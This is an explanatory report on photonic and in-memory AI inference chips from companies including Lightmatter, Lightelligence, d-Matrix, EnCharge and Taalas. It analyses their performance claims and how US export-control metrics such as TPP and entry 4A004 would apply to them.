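Light can finish a matrix multiplication in the fraction of a nanosecond it takes to cross a chip. In April 2025, two companies published measurements of complete photonic processors in Nature. Lightmatter, based in California, ran several well-known neural networks on its processor. Lightelligence, based in Shanghai, used its processor to search for good solutions to optimization problems. A group at Tsinghua University claims up to 90,000 times the efficiency of Lightmatter's processor for its published chips, largely because it counts operations very differently.

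Unlike the memristor chips, most photonic processors can't store a model's weights in the optical components that apply them, so electronic memory has to supply the weights.

### Three ways to multiply with light

The easiest method to follow uses brightness. Suppose a beam of 0.8 milliwatts represents one input, and a modulator, a component that dims light by a chosen amount, lets half of it through. A second beam of 0.5 milliwatts meets a modulator that passes one fifth. Both beams land on the same photodetector, which produces a current in proportion to the total light:

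0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The detector adds the signals, as the shared wire does in a crossbar, and designers typically handle signed weights by subtracting one detector's current from another's.

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer relies on light being a wave. It mixes two beams, delays one of the mixtures slightly and mixes them again, so that the waves reinforce or cancel each other at the two outputs. If the incoming waves have amplitudes a and b, the outgoing ones are, apart from a shift in timing:

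a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ

The delay sets θ, so each interferometer multiplies a pair of numbers by a 2 × 2 matrix. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can apply any rotation to N inputs. Two such meshes with a row of adjustable dimmers between them can apply any matrix, up to an overall scale. That takes N² components, or 4,096 for a 64 × 64 matrix. But each weight depends on many delays, so changing one weight can mean resetting much of the mesh.

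A diffractive processor needs no adjustable parts. Light spreads out after passing through a finely patterned layer, so each point on the next surface receives light from many points on the layer. Engineers calculate a pattern that directs light from pictures of shoes to one detector and light from pictures of shirts to another, then etch it into the layer.

The methods differ in how easily a user can load a new model. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by Lightelligence staff, compares most of the designs in the table.

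| Design | What sets the weight | Changing the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness modulators | A voltage on each modulator | Fast in suitable materials |
| Interferometer mesh | The delay in each interferometer | Possible at any time, but slow if heaters set the delays |
| Microrings (tiny loops that each respond to one colour) | The tuning of each ring | Possible at any time, but the rings drift with temperature |
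| Optical phase-change devices | The state of an alloy | Slow, and it wears the device out |
| Diffractive layers | The shape of the layer | Impossible after manufacture, unless a programmable display replaces the layer |

*120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes the device that holds the speed record for changing weights. It changes its weight 60 billion times a second, fast enough to train on the chip. But it has only two modulators and performs one MAC at a time, so its throughput is 60 billion MACs a second, or 0.12 TOPS counting each MAC as two operations. That is about 8,000 times less than an H200 at 16 bits.

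### Lightmatter's six-chip processor

Lightmatter's processor combines electronic control chips with four photonic cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

On its photonic processor, Lightmatter ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model that classifies text) and a reinforcement-learning program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also describes NanoGPT, a small text generator that imitated Shakespeare. Liu and colleagues report that an 18-layer ResNet, without retraining, reached 97.8% of the accuracy it had on digital hardware when classifying small photographs. For example, if the digital version were right 95% of the time, the photonic one would be right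 about 93% of the time.

This is better than earlier photonic chips achieved, and much of the improvement comes from a number format called adaptive block floating point. For example, an 8-bit converter with enough range for the block (12, 3, −6) has steps of about 0.1, so it rounds the block (0.12, 0.03, −0.06) to roughly (0.1, 0, −0.1). Lightmatter's format divides each block by its own largest value, which turns both into (1, 0.25, −0.5), and digital circuits restore the sizes afterwards.

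The processor also amplifies the analog result before converting it. A gain of 8 makes the converter's steps effectively eight times finer, but clips any result above an eighth of the full range.

The format doesn't fully solve the outlier problem in large language models, because one huge value still reduces the precision of the other numbers in its block. Lightmatter's published workloads are too small to show how much this matters.

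Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reported that Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's chips match electronic ones in raw performance. This overstates the performance of Lightmatter's chip. Its processor performs about 0.8 TOPS per watt, while an H200, rated at 700 watts, performs about 1.4 at 16 bits. A full rack of 64 photonic processors would have the peak speed of about four H200s. The processor also contains 50 billion transistors, although Lightmatter calls the technology non-transistor-based.

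*Building What Comes Next* advertises an efficiency of 262 trillion operations per watt, about 320 times the figure implied by the measured speed and power. Lightmatter doesn't explain what it counts. The number is exactly four times 65.5, so it may be a speed multiplied by the number of cores and mislabelled as an efficiency. Counting only the optical part's power could also give a very high figure, because the electronics use most of the power.

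Even the figure of 65.5 trillion operations per second is ambiguous, because it could count each MAC as one operation or two. The four cores together perform 65,536 MACs in each step, so the figure fits one billion steps per second if a MAC counts as one operation, or half a billion if it counts as two. The processor's TPP at 16 bits is about 1,048 if Lightmatter followed the usual convention of counting each MAC as two operations, but about 2,097 if it counted each as one. The higher score passes the 1,600 limit, where performance density starts to matter. Both scores assume that optical MACs count at all, and that 16 is the right bit length even though the numbers go through the optics in a coarser fixed-point form.

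The US foundry rule could cover this processor more easily than IBM's chips. If most of its 50 billion transistors are on the 12-nanometre control chips, the package exceeds the rule's 30-billion-transistor ceiling.

### Lightelligence's fast loop

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, has a single 64 × 64 matrix and more than 16,000 photonic components. It uses brightness modulators because they are easier to calibrate and less sensitive to heat than interferometers. Liu and colleagues report an average precision of 7.61 bits.

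PACE solves Ising problems, in which a set of variables can each be up or down and the aim is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy. Many scheduling and routing problems can take this form. As Lightelligence's Maurice Steinman explained to Dumé, the chip goes through a loop:

1. It encodes the current guess as 64 beams that are either bright or dark.
2. The modulators and detectors multiply the guess by the matrix.
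3. Electronic circuits compare each result with a threshold, which gives a new set of 64 bright or dark values.
4. The new guess goes back into the optics, until the values settle.

The chip deliberately adds some noise, which helps it escape from mediocre solutions. A language model would get no such benefit.

Each round takes about 3 nanoseconds, so one 64 × 64 multiplication per round comes to 2.7 TOPS. The Nature paper also gives a top rate of one billion of these multiplications a second, or 8.2 TOPS, because a new input can enter the optics before the previous result has come out. The Ising loop can't use that rate, since each round depends on the result of the one before. On paper, 8.2 TOPS just exceeds the 8-TOPS limit in entry 3A991, the weaker US control that doesn't require a digital unit.

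Dumé reported that PACE solves an Ising problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Five nanoseconds is too short for two rounds, so the figure more likely describes a single round. MForum, a Russian electronics site, reported that PACE is 100 times faster than an RTX 3080, a gaming GPU from 2020. A 64 × 64 matrix is also far too small to use a GPU's full capacity. PACE does have low latency, but the comparison has little bearing on AI.

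Lightelligence announced PACE in 2021, so the chip was not new in 2025. Wheeler (2022), in *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute*, called it a proof of concept. Its successor has a 128 × 128 matrix and, according to Lightelligence's *PACE 2*, more than 40,000 photonic devices and an 8-bit output. In *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026), the company claims that the new card has run complex commercial models and had lower latency than GPUs on specific algorithms, but it names neither the models nor the algorithms. Lightelligence (2026) adds in a press release that the card works with PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks.

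### Tsinghua's chips and the counting of diffraction

Tsinghua's ACCEL chip, published in Nature in 2023, sends an image through a diffractive layer and then into analog electronics that finish the classification. The image arrives as light and the electronics work directly with the detectors' currents, so the chip avoids most of the usual signal conversions. Its designers reported 4.6 peta-operations per second (4,600 TOPS) and 74.8 peta-operations per second per watt, and attributed more than 99% of the operations to the optics.

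Most of those operations are paths of light. For example, a patterned layer of 400 × 400 points that shines on 32 × 32 detectors has about 164 million paths between points and detectors. Counting each path as a MAC, or two operations, gives 328 million operations per image. At the designers' reported time of 72 nanoseconds per image, that is about 4.6 peta-operations per second.

The layer in this example has only 160,000 points, however, so designers can't choose the 164 million weights independently. By this method of counting, any lens or frosted window also performs an enormous number of operations. Counting the paths doesn't measure how much work the task needs, either. ACCEL classified pictures of clothing from a standard test set with 85.5% accuracy, while a simple linear classifier gets about 84% with 7,840 MACs per picture.

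ACCEL's claimed speed could badly mislead a regulator who took it at face value. At 4 bits, the chip would have a TPP of 18,400, above the H200's 15,832. At 1 bit, its TPP would be 4,600, just below the main US limit. The current rule probably excludes ACCEL because the chip has no obvious digital processing unit, and in this case the exclusion does no harm.

Tsinghua's Taichi chip, published in Science in 2024, puts diffractive parts before and after a mesh of interferometers. The mesh is adjustable, so the chip is less tied to one task. Its designers divided a large classification problem among many small optical networks and recognised handwritten characters from 1,623 classes with 91.89% accuracy. They report 160 TOPS per watt, about 1/470 of ACCEL's figure. Taichi is more flexible than ACCEL, which is a good reason not to rank photonic designs by TOPS per watt.

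Later in 2024, the group published a training method in Nature, associated with a system called Taichi-II. The usual backward step in training needs an accurate digital model of the optics. The new method gets the same information by sending extra light forward through the actual hardware, so training accounts for the hardware's imperfections. Researchers have used it to train optical systems for tasks such as image classification, but not to train a large language model.

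Lightelligence's online library lists another paper from the group, *Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing*. A million TOPS is about 1,000 times the H200's 16-bit speed, though the comparison depends on how one counts the operations performed by diffraction.

LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua, generates images instead of classifying them. Así Sucede's *Científicos chinos desarrollan un chip fotónico pionero para inteligencia artificial* reports that it has more than two million photonic neurons and can also transfer artistic styles and remove noise from video. Images suit this kind of hardware because a picture is already a pattern of light, unlike text, which the chip has not produced.

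Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in Nature in 2025, shines light from tiny LEDs through a programmable panel onto detectors. Analog electronics feed the result back to the LEDs until the signals stop changing. The signals stay analog from round to round, which avoids repeated conversion between analog and digital. The prototype applied 256 weights at a time and handled small image, medical-scan and financial problems. Microsoft projects 500 TOPS per watt for a larger machine that it hasn't built.

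### Why fast optics still wait for memory

A photonic core that multiplies by an N × N matrix performs N² MACs but converts only N inputs and N outputs, or N/2 MACs per conversion. The ratio is 64 for one of Lightmatter's cores, 2 for the 4 × 4 matrices in the 2026 programmable optical chip *LightIN*, and about 2.3 for the nine inputs and three outputs in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026). We can therefore infer little about efficiency at scale from small demonstrations. *What is next for LLMs?*, a 2025 review, reports that converters filled more than half the chip in some photonic designs for transformers.

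These figures assume that the weights stay in place. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights at a time, so running Llama 3 70B would mean loading new ones more than a million times for each token. With memory as fast as the H200's, each load of 16-bit weights would take about 27 nanoseconds, while the multiplication takes at most 2 nanoseconds.

For a single user, the optics would be idle more than 90% of the time, and each token would take at least 29 milliseconds. An H200 has the same limit because it would have to load the same 140 gigabytes of weights. To keep the optics busy, the processor would have to use each set of weights for about 14 tokens before the next set arrived. Making the optics ten times faster would raise that number to about 140 without shortening the single user's wait.

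Keeping every weight in an optical component would avoid having to load weights, but optical components are far larger than electronic ones. Each of Lightmatter's cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres and holds 16,384 weights. At that density, the weights of Llama 3 70B would cover about 1,500 square metres.

Neurophos, a Texas startup, plans to make modulators 10,000 times smaller than the usual ones and a chip that performs 470 peta-operations per second at 4 bits, Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*. The planned chip still needs 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, electronic vector units and a lot of SRAM. Its optical core is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix running at 56 billion steps a second. The core's inputs alone would require 28 terabytes per second at 4 bits, nearly six times the H200's memory bandwidth, so they have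 to come from SRAM on the chip. Neurophos is aiming for prefill rather than decode.

By the usual convention, one such core performs 112 peta-operations per second, about a quarter of the claimed total. Jacobs writes that only one core fits on each die, so the source of the rest is unclear. If the chip works as advertised and its optical MACs count, its TPP will be about 1.9 million, nearly 400 times the main US limit. Otherwise, the TPP will include only the vector units and other digital circuits. Mass production is several years away, so regulators have some time to decide whether optical MACs count.

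Existing photonic processors are far from frontier use. The larger of the two original BERT models has 340 million weights, about 1/200 as many as Llama 3 70B. One of Lightmatter's processors would take about 3,000 years at peak speed to do as many operations as Llama 3 70B's training took. The company has demonstrated the processor for running trained models.

Lightmatter acknowledges that moving data would limit efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy. It now concentrates on optical links between chips, and its roadmap puts photonic computing in 2030 or later. Lightelligence is moving in a similar direction. Li (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026* that the company believes the main challenge has shifted from making chips faster to moving data across large GPU clusters.

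Lightelligence and its backers in China are still pursuing computing with light. Stan (2026) reports in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* that the company and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are supporting a new laboratory to develop light-based AI chips as an alternative to restricted American ones. Lightelligence sells both interconnects and computing cards, and MForum puts its 2025 revenue at 106 million yuan (about $15 million).

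### The older entry for optical and neural computers

A purely photonic chip falls outside 3A090, but an older US export entry, 4A004, covers some unusual computers by type. It sets no minimum speed, so applying it doesn't require counting optical operations. It also covers components "specially designed" for these computers, which could include a chip sold on its own. Exporting covered items to China and a number of other countries requires a licence on national-security grounds.

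The definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, are short:

- **Systolic array computers** let the user control the flow and modification of data dynamically, down to individual logic gates.
- **Neural computers** mimic neurons, and have hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many computing components "based on previous data".
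- **Optical computers** use light to represent data, and their "computational logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices".

A hybrid such as PACE meets half of the optical definition because it represents data with light. Whether it meets the rest depends on what counts as a "computational logic element". If the multiplier counts, PACE probably qualifies, because light passes from one optical component to the next during a multiplication. But "logic" more naturally suggests the decision step, and in PACE an electronic circuit compares each result with the threshold. "Directly coupled" also suggests that one optical device drives the next without electronics in between, and in PACE this happens only within a single round.

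The second reading seems somewhat stronger, and it would exclude Lightmatter's processor too. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that comes closer to the definition because it performs all the key steps of a neural network on one photonic chip, but the steps between multiplications still use small electronic circuits that respond to some of the light. Diffractive chips such as LightGen may fit best. The entry could therefore include LightGen, which generates images but can't run a language model, and leave out Lightmatter's hybrid processor, which can run a small one.

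The neural definition requires hardware to learn by changing its weights in response to earlier data. A processor that only runs trained models doesn't do this, so it probably falls outside the definition, as IBM's inference chips would. Tsinghua's memristor chip, which learns on-chip, fits much better. The definition also requires the hardware to change the number of connections, though an exporter might have to concede that setting a weight to zero removes one.

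Other countries also have this problem. The Federal Register (2018) lists 4A004 among the entries that officials revised to match the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, not including China.

A neighbouring entry, 4A003, does count operations, but only for digital computers. It uses Adjusted Peak Performance, which BIS's *Part 772* still defined in August 2026 as a rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. An exporter multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds the results. The limit is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector processor that performs 100 trillion 64-bit operations per second scores 90, which is over the limit. One that handles only 16-bit numbers scores zero at any speed. Photonic processors would score zero even if the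 rule covered analog computers, because none comes close to 64-bit precision.

Another entry, 4A994, covers hybrid computers whose converters have at least 32 channels, a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign, and 200,000 conversions a second. PACE has enough channels and is thousands of times faster, but its results are accurate to fewer than 8 bits. The resolution requirement made sense when engineers wanted analog computers for accurate simulation. Designers of AI chips accept lower precision in exchange for speed, so a chip can be much faster than the entry requires and still fall outside it.

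## Inference chips that keep the weights on the chip

Photonic processors multiply quickly, but they have to keep loading weights from electronic memory. Three startups have designed chips that move weights a shorter distance or not at all. d-Matrix builds digital arithmetic into SRAM arrays, EnCharge AI adds up electric charge in its memory arrays, and Taalas builds the weights of one language model into the circuit. All three chips are for inference, which means running models already trained on other hardware.

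These are commercial designs with published specifications, so an exporter can try to score them. Nearly every figure in the table comes from the company behind the chip.

| | d-Matrix Corsair card | EnCharge EN100 laptop card | Taalas HC1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 6 nanometres | 16 nanometres | 6 nanometres |
| Memory on the chip | 2 GB at 150 TB/s | No figure found | About 8 billion fixed weights, plus SRAM |
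| Memory beside the chip | 256 GB at 400 GB/s | 32 GB at 68 GB/s | No high-bandwidth memory |
| Speed | 2,400 TOPS at 8 bits, 9,600 at 4 bits | Over 200 TOPS | About 17,000 tokens per second, no TOPS figure |
| Power | 600 W | 8.25 W | About 200 W |
| Status in late 2026 | In production, for selected customers | Early access, no announced shipments | Technology demonstrator |

### Corsair's digital arithmetic

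Corsair is a plug-in card for servers. Its arrays store each weight as ordinary bits and calculate with digital logic, so each signal only has to represent a 0 or a 1.

Take a weight of 5 and an input of 6, which is 110 in binary. In the simplest version of the method, the input arrives one bit at a time. The circuit doubles its running total, then adds the weight if the new bit is 1:

- first bit (1): 5
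- second bit (1): 2 × 5 + 5 = 15
- third bit (0): 2 × 15 + 0 = 30

The answer is always exact, unlike a crossbar's. Corsair combines this bit-by-bit method with parallel multiplication. In the talk *CORSAIR*, d-Matrix's technology chief (Bhoja, 2025) explains that each array multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix at 8 bits or a 64 × 128 matrix at 4 bits. Halving the bit length therefore doubles the number of columns. It presumably also halves the number of steps each input takes, which would explain why the card's speed quadruples instead of doubling.

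Anyone who knows the design can count the MACs. TechInsights' *D-Matrix Transforms SRAMS For AI* describes an earlier test chip with eight cores, each of which performs 2,048 8-bit MACs per clock cycle. Each MAC counts as two operations, so at 1 GHz the chip performs 8 × 2,048 × 2 billion operations per second, or about 33 TOPS, which matches the reported speed.

### Corsair's score

d-Matrix publishes Corsair's peak speed at each bit length, so its TPP is easy to calculate. d-Matrix (2024) also specifies that the speeds are for dense matrices, as the rule requires.

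- card at 8 bits: 2,400 × 8 = 19,200
- card at 4 bits: 9,600 × 4 = 38,400

The higher score is the one that matters, but the export entry covers integrated circuits, and a card has two of them. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* describes each as a package of four chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip). A package scores 19,200, four times the main limit of 4,800. A single chiplet would score 4,800, equal to the limit.

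Performance density gives the same result. d-Matrix says a card has 3,200 square millimetres of silicon. If all of that is logic, the density is about 12, or about twice the 5.92 limit. Corsair is fully an in-memory chip and falls in the upper tier on any reading of the rule.

A Corsair package also scores higher than an H200 (15,832), but the two chips suit different workloads. At 8 bits, the Corsair card can do 16 operations for each byte that its SRAM delivers. An H200 can do about 412, assuming its speed doubles from 16 bits to 8. Decoding for a single user takes two operations per byte at this precision, so a batch of about 8 users can keep Corsair's arithmetic units busy, while an H200 needs about 200. Corsair should therefore be much faster for small groups of users, provided the whole model is in SRAM. If the weights have to come from the card's DRAM, Corsair has a twelfth of the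 H200's bandwidth.

Under the January 2026 policy on exports to China, a Corsair package could qualify for case-by-case review because it scores below 21,000 and the policy limits only DRAM bandwidth, not SRAM bandwidth.

Bhoja gives the memory arrays' efficiency as 38 TOPS per watt. The whole card achieves 4 TOPS per watt at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits if it draws its full 600 watts, though Bhoja expects real workloads to use 60% to 80% of the worst-case power.

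### What Corsair has been shown to do

d-Matrix (2026) announced in June that Corsair was in full production, with volume shipments to selected customers to begin that summer. ServerNews' *Parasail скрестила NVIDIA Hopper и Blackwell с d-Matrix Corsair* reports that the cloud company Parasail is using Nvidia GPUs for prefill and Corsair for decode. This is a sensible division of labour, since bandwidth is Corsair's strength. Nvidia has made a similar move by adding Groq's accelerators to its own GPUs.

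The evidence for Corsair's speed is weaker. d-Matrix cites "independent testing" by Gimlet Labs, in which adding Corsair to GPUs cut a response time from 24 seconds to less than two. But d-Matrix had announced in March that Gimlet would offer Corsair in its cloud, so Gimlet has a commercial interest in the result.

The test used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. If only the first four of five drafted tokens pass, the large model keeps those four and replaces the fifth. Checking a draft is like processing a short prompt, which GPUs do well, and a small drafting model could fit in Corsair's SRAM. The result is useful evidence about a system that combines GPUs with Corsair, but it doesn't show that Corsair can serve a large model by itself.

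d-Matrix is also working on the shortage of memory. According to Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*, the company plans to release a successor in 2027 with DRAM stacked under the logic. d-Matrix claims that this memory will have ten times the bandwidth and energy efficiency of the high-bandwidth memory on GPUs.

### EN100 and arithmetic with charge

EnCharge's chip is analog, but it adds charge on capacitors, whereas IBM's chips add currents. A capacitor stores charge on two separated pieces of metal. When a switch connects several equal capacitors with different voltages, the charge spreads out until they all have the average voltage. Multiplying that average by the number of capacitors gives the sum of the original voltages.

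*CAP-RAM* (2021) shows how this becomes a multiplication in a separate academic design. SRAM cells hold the bits of the weights, and a capacitor beside them receives a voltage that represents the input. The capacitor keeps that voltage if the weight bit is 1, but if the bit is 0, a transistor pulls the capacitor up to the supply voltage, which represents zero.

Suppose the supply is 1 volt and each unit of input lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts. Four inputs of 4, 2, 6 and 8 meet weight bits of 1, 0, 1 and 0:

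- The four capacitors end up at 0.8, 1, 0.7 and 1 volts.
- Connecting them gives an average of 0.875 volts, which is 0.125 below the supply.
- Four times 0.125 is 0.5 volts, or 10 units, and the right answer is 4 + 6 = 10.

The method is more precise than adding currents because a capacitor's behaviour depends mainly on the size and spacing of its metal, which chip factories control well. Some error remains, partly because a little leftover charge escapes when a transistor switches off and disturbs the result.

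If EnCharge also stores its weights as bits, the EN100 has a clearer bit length than a crossbar does. Either way, EnCharge's software supports 8-bit and 4-bit models, so an exporter has only two plausible bit lengths to choose from.

EnCharge AI's product page, *EN100*, describes a laptop card with one chip and a workstation card that reaches about 1,000 TOPS using 40 watts. According to the company's launch announcement, the workstation card has four processors, or about 250 TOPS each. Peddie (2026) points out in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that EnCharge doesn't state the precision behind its 200 TOPS figure. The precision is probably 8 bits, because the product page gives the efficiency of the processor cores at 8 bits.

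Reported efficiency falls as the count includes more of the hardware. Naveen Verma, EnCharge's chief executive, cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication in earlier published chips. EnCharge says the EN100's cores reach up to 40, and Peddie calculates about 24 for the whole laptop card. In Aerospace & Defense Technology's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications*, Verma says that matrix multiplications are 95% to 99% of the operations in inference, but that other parts of the chip take up much of the power and area.

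The EN100 keeps a language model's weights in DRAM on the card rather than on the chip. Peddie estimates that reading them would limit a laptop card to about 10 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits, and four chips sharing a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits to about 8. Peddie found no published language-model benchmark to check these limits against. Matching the memory bandwidth of one H200 would take 71 laptop cards using about 590 watts in total, not much less than the H200's 700.

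### EN100's score and the exemption for chips outside data centres

If the analog MACs count, an EN100 at 200 TOPS and 8 bits scores 200 × 8 = 1,600, the level at which performance density starts to matter. Each chip in the workstation version scores about 2,000. At the same speed but 4 bits, the scores would be 800 and about 1,000.

If the analog MACs don't count, only the digital circuits contribute to the score. EnCharge doesn't publish the speed of those circuits, but the 95% figure allows a rough guess. If they did 5% of the operations at the same pace, they would provide about 10 TOPS, for a score of about 80 at 8 bits or 160 at 16 bits. Whether analog MACs count could therefore change the score by a factor of 10 or 20.

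The EN100's area counts because the chip is made at 16 nanometres. With a TPP of 1,600, it would be in the upper tier if its area were less than about 270 square millimetres. It seems likely to be that small, because the laptop card measures only 22 by 80 millimetres and also holds 32 gigabytes of memory.

All this is probably irrelevant to the EN100, because chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800, and the EN100 scores well below that. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, the exemption also applies to several entries for computers, so a laptop doesn't become a controlled computer just because it contains an exempt chip. If a laptop chip scores 4,800 or more, the exporter may still be able to use a licence exception.

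EnCharge sells the EN100 mainly for laptops and workstations, which fits the exemption well. But the product page also offers the larger card for "on-prem servers" and "multi-user environments", and a company's server room could reasonably be called a small data centre. If officials took that view, the chip could lose its exemption because of this marketing, though EnCharge could easily change the wording. The test concerns how the maker designs and markets the chip, so exempt chips stay exempt even if a buyer puts a thousand of them in a data centre.

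A later chip of this kind could also reach the 4,800 ceiling and lose the exemption while still being a laptop product. At the 24 TOPS per watt that Peddie calculates, 600 TOPS at 8 bits, which scores 4,800, would take about 25 watts. A large laptop can supply that much. An H200 would need over 200 watts for the same score.

This is a small concern for now. As of November 2026, Peddie had found no published price, shipment figures or release date. In Investment Reports' *Naveen Verma* (2026), Verma said he expected larger deployments in the later part of 2027.

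### Taalas builds in one model

Taalas's HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that the weights sit in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. SRAM on the same chip holds the key-value cache and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that let users fine-tune the model slightly.

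Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, claims that one transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication. The details are secret, but one plausible method relies on a 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values. If the input is 5, a circuit could calculate all 16 products once (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75) and put each on its own wire. A weight of 3 would then be a transistor connected to the wire that carries 15. Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* reports that a new model requires changes to the metal layers but not a full redesign, which would fit this method.

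If the chip does work this way, counting its multiplications is slightly odd, because thousands of weights that share an input would need only 16 multiplications between them. The chip would then select one of those 16 products for each weight. The TPP formula refers to multiply-accumulate "computation", so counting the results is the more natural reading.

Taalas reports that the chip runs at over 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, measured in its own laboratory with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the exact figure as 16,960. AI Central noted in March 2026 that nobody had published an independent test, but Taalas offers a public chatbot that runs on the chip, so outsiders can at least see that it is fast.

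AI Central repeats a claim that the HC1 is 74 times faster than an H200, which implies about 230 tokens per second for the H200. That is realistic for one user, because the H200 has to read 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for each token, which limits it to 300 tokens per second. But an operator would normally serve many users at once. With 200 users, each with 2,000 tokens of context, the H200's bandwidth would allow about 14,000 tokens per second in total. This is close to the HC1's output, though each user would get only about 70 tokens per second.

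The HC1 also uses compressed weights, which *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second* (beAroundHere) describes as a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. An H200 with 4-bit weights would have a single-user limit of about 1,200 tokens per second instead of 300, so some of the HC1's advantage comes from lower precision.

### A lower bound from tokens per second

Taalas publishes no TOPS figure, but the throughput gives a minimum. Producing one token takes about one MAC, or two operations, for each weight:

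TPP ≥ tokens per second × 2 × number of weights × bit length ÷ 10^12

At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 performs at least 272 trillion operations per second. The formula counts some weights that the chip only looks up and doesn't multiply by, but it also leaves out some arithmetic in attention, and these two small errors nearly cancel.

The longer input to each multiplication is at least 6 bits for part of the model, but it could be 8 or 16, depending on how the chip represents the values passed between layers. The chip's area is 815 square millimetres, all of it made with a non-planar process.

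| Longest input | Minimum TPP | Performance density | Tier, if this is the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1,632 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 8 bits | 2,176 | 2.7 | Neither |
| 16 bits | 4,352 | 5.3 | Lower |

At 8 bits, the HC1 scores just under 2,400, where the lower tier begins for a chip with its density. It would reach that threshold at 18,750 tokens per second. The score calculated from throughput is only a minimum, so the true score could easily be higher.

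The foundry rule would catch the HC1 more reliably. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors, well over the rule's ceiling, so only a lower score from an approved or authorized designer could overcome the presumption.

### What a peak rate means for one model

The rule uses the theoretical maximum speed. On a GPU, that depends on the multipliers, and multiplying almost any large matrix can come near it. On the HC1, the weights belong to particular layers of one model, so with a single user the circuits for 31 of the 32 layers may be idle at any moment.

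If each layer could start on another user's token as soon as it finished the last one, the peak could be up to 32 times higher, or about 70,000 at 8 bits. The chip could probably never sustain that, because the caches of 32 users with 2,000 tokens each would take up about 4 gigabytes even at 8 bits per number. That is twice the SRAM on a whole Corsair card, which has four times as much silicon. The rule is unclear on whether a theoretical peak has to be one that some real workload could reach.

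Mixtures of experts cause the opposite problem. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which a group of Taalas chips runs DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the throughput formula gives a total score of about 7,100 at 8 bits. The model would fill 84 chips at the HC1's capacity of 8 billion weights each, so the minimum score per chip would be about 85. A regulator who relied on tokens per second would conclude that the chips had very little computing power.

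TPP also doesn't reflect which model a fixed-weight chip contains, though that is the most important fact about the chip. An HC1 can't train anything, and anyone can already download its model, Llama 3.1 8B, so exporting the chip adds little beyond speed and lower power use. But exporting a chip with the same TPP and a secret frontier model built into it would give the buyer a working copy of that model.

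Taalas has not announced that it has built such a chip. MPost's *Taalas Launches Custom AI Chip HC1* reported in February that the company planned a mid-sized reasoning model for the spring and a frontier model on a second-generation chip later in the year. According to Elektroniktidningen, turning a finished model into a chip takes two months, and developing the chip costs about a hundredth as much as training the model. Even so, if the model's developer replaces it after a few months, there is little time to earn back the cost of developing the chip.

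AMD seems willing to take the risk. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported in August that AMD planned to buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies expected the deal to close in the fourth quarter if regulators approved it.

### Cerebras and the cost of small on-chip memory

Since 2024, Cerebras has sold access to large models running on digital chips with a lot of SRAM, which makes it a useful comparison. Its chip, the WSE-3, takes up most of a silicon wafer. Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, described it as having 900,000 cores, 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of memory. Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for the 70-billion-weight version. Willison got 1,833 in the company's chat demo, a small but independent check. According to AI Central, Cerebras's hardware can also train models.

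Both Llama models date from 2024, so these speeds alone don't show that Cerebras serves the strongest models of 2026. But Cerebras does offer paying customers a 70-billion-weight model, which none of the three newer chips has publicly matched.

Cerebras's chip also shows how far the throughput method can underestimate TPP. At 16 bits, 1,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B gives a minimum TPP of about 460. But if each of the chip's 900,000 cores did just one 16-bit MAC per nanosecond, its TPP would be 28,800, more than 60 times as much. The HC1's true peak could be similarly far above its minimum.

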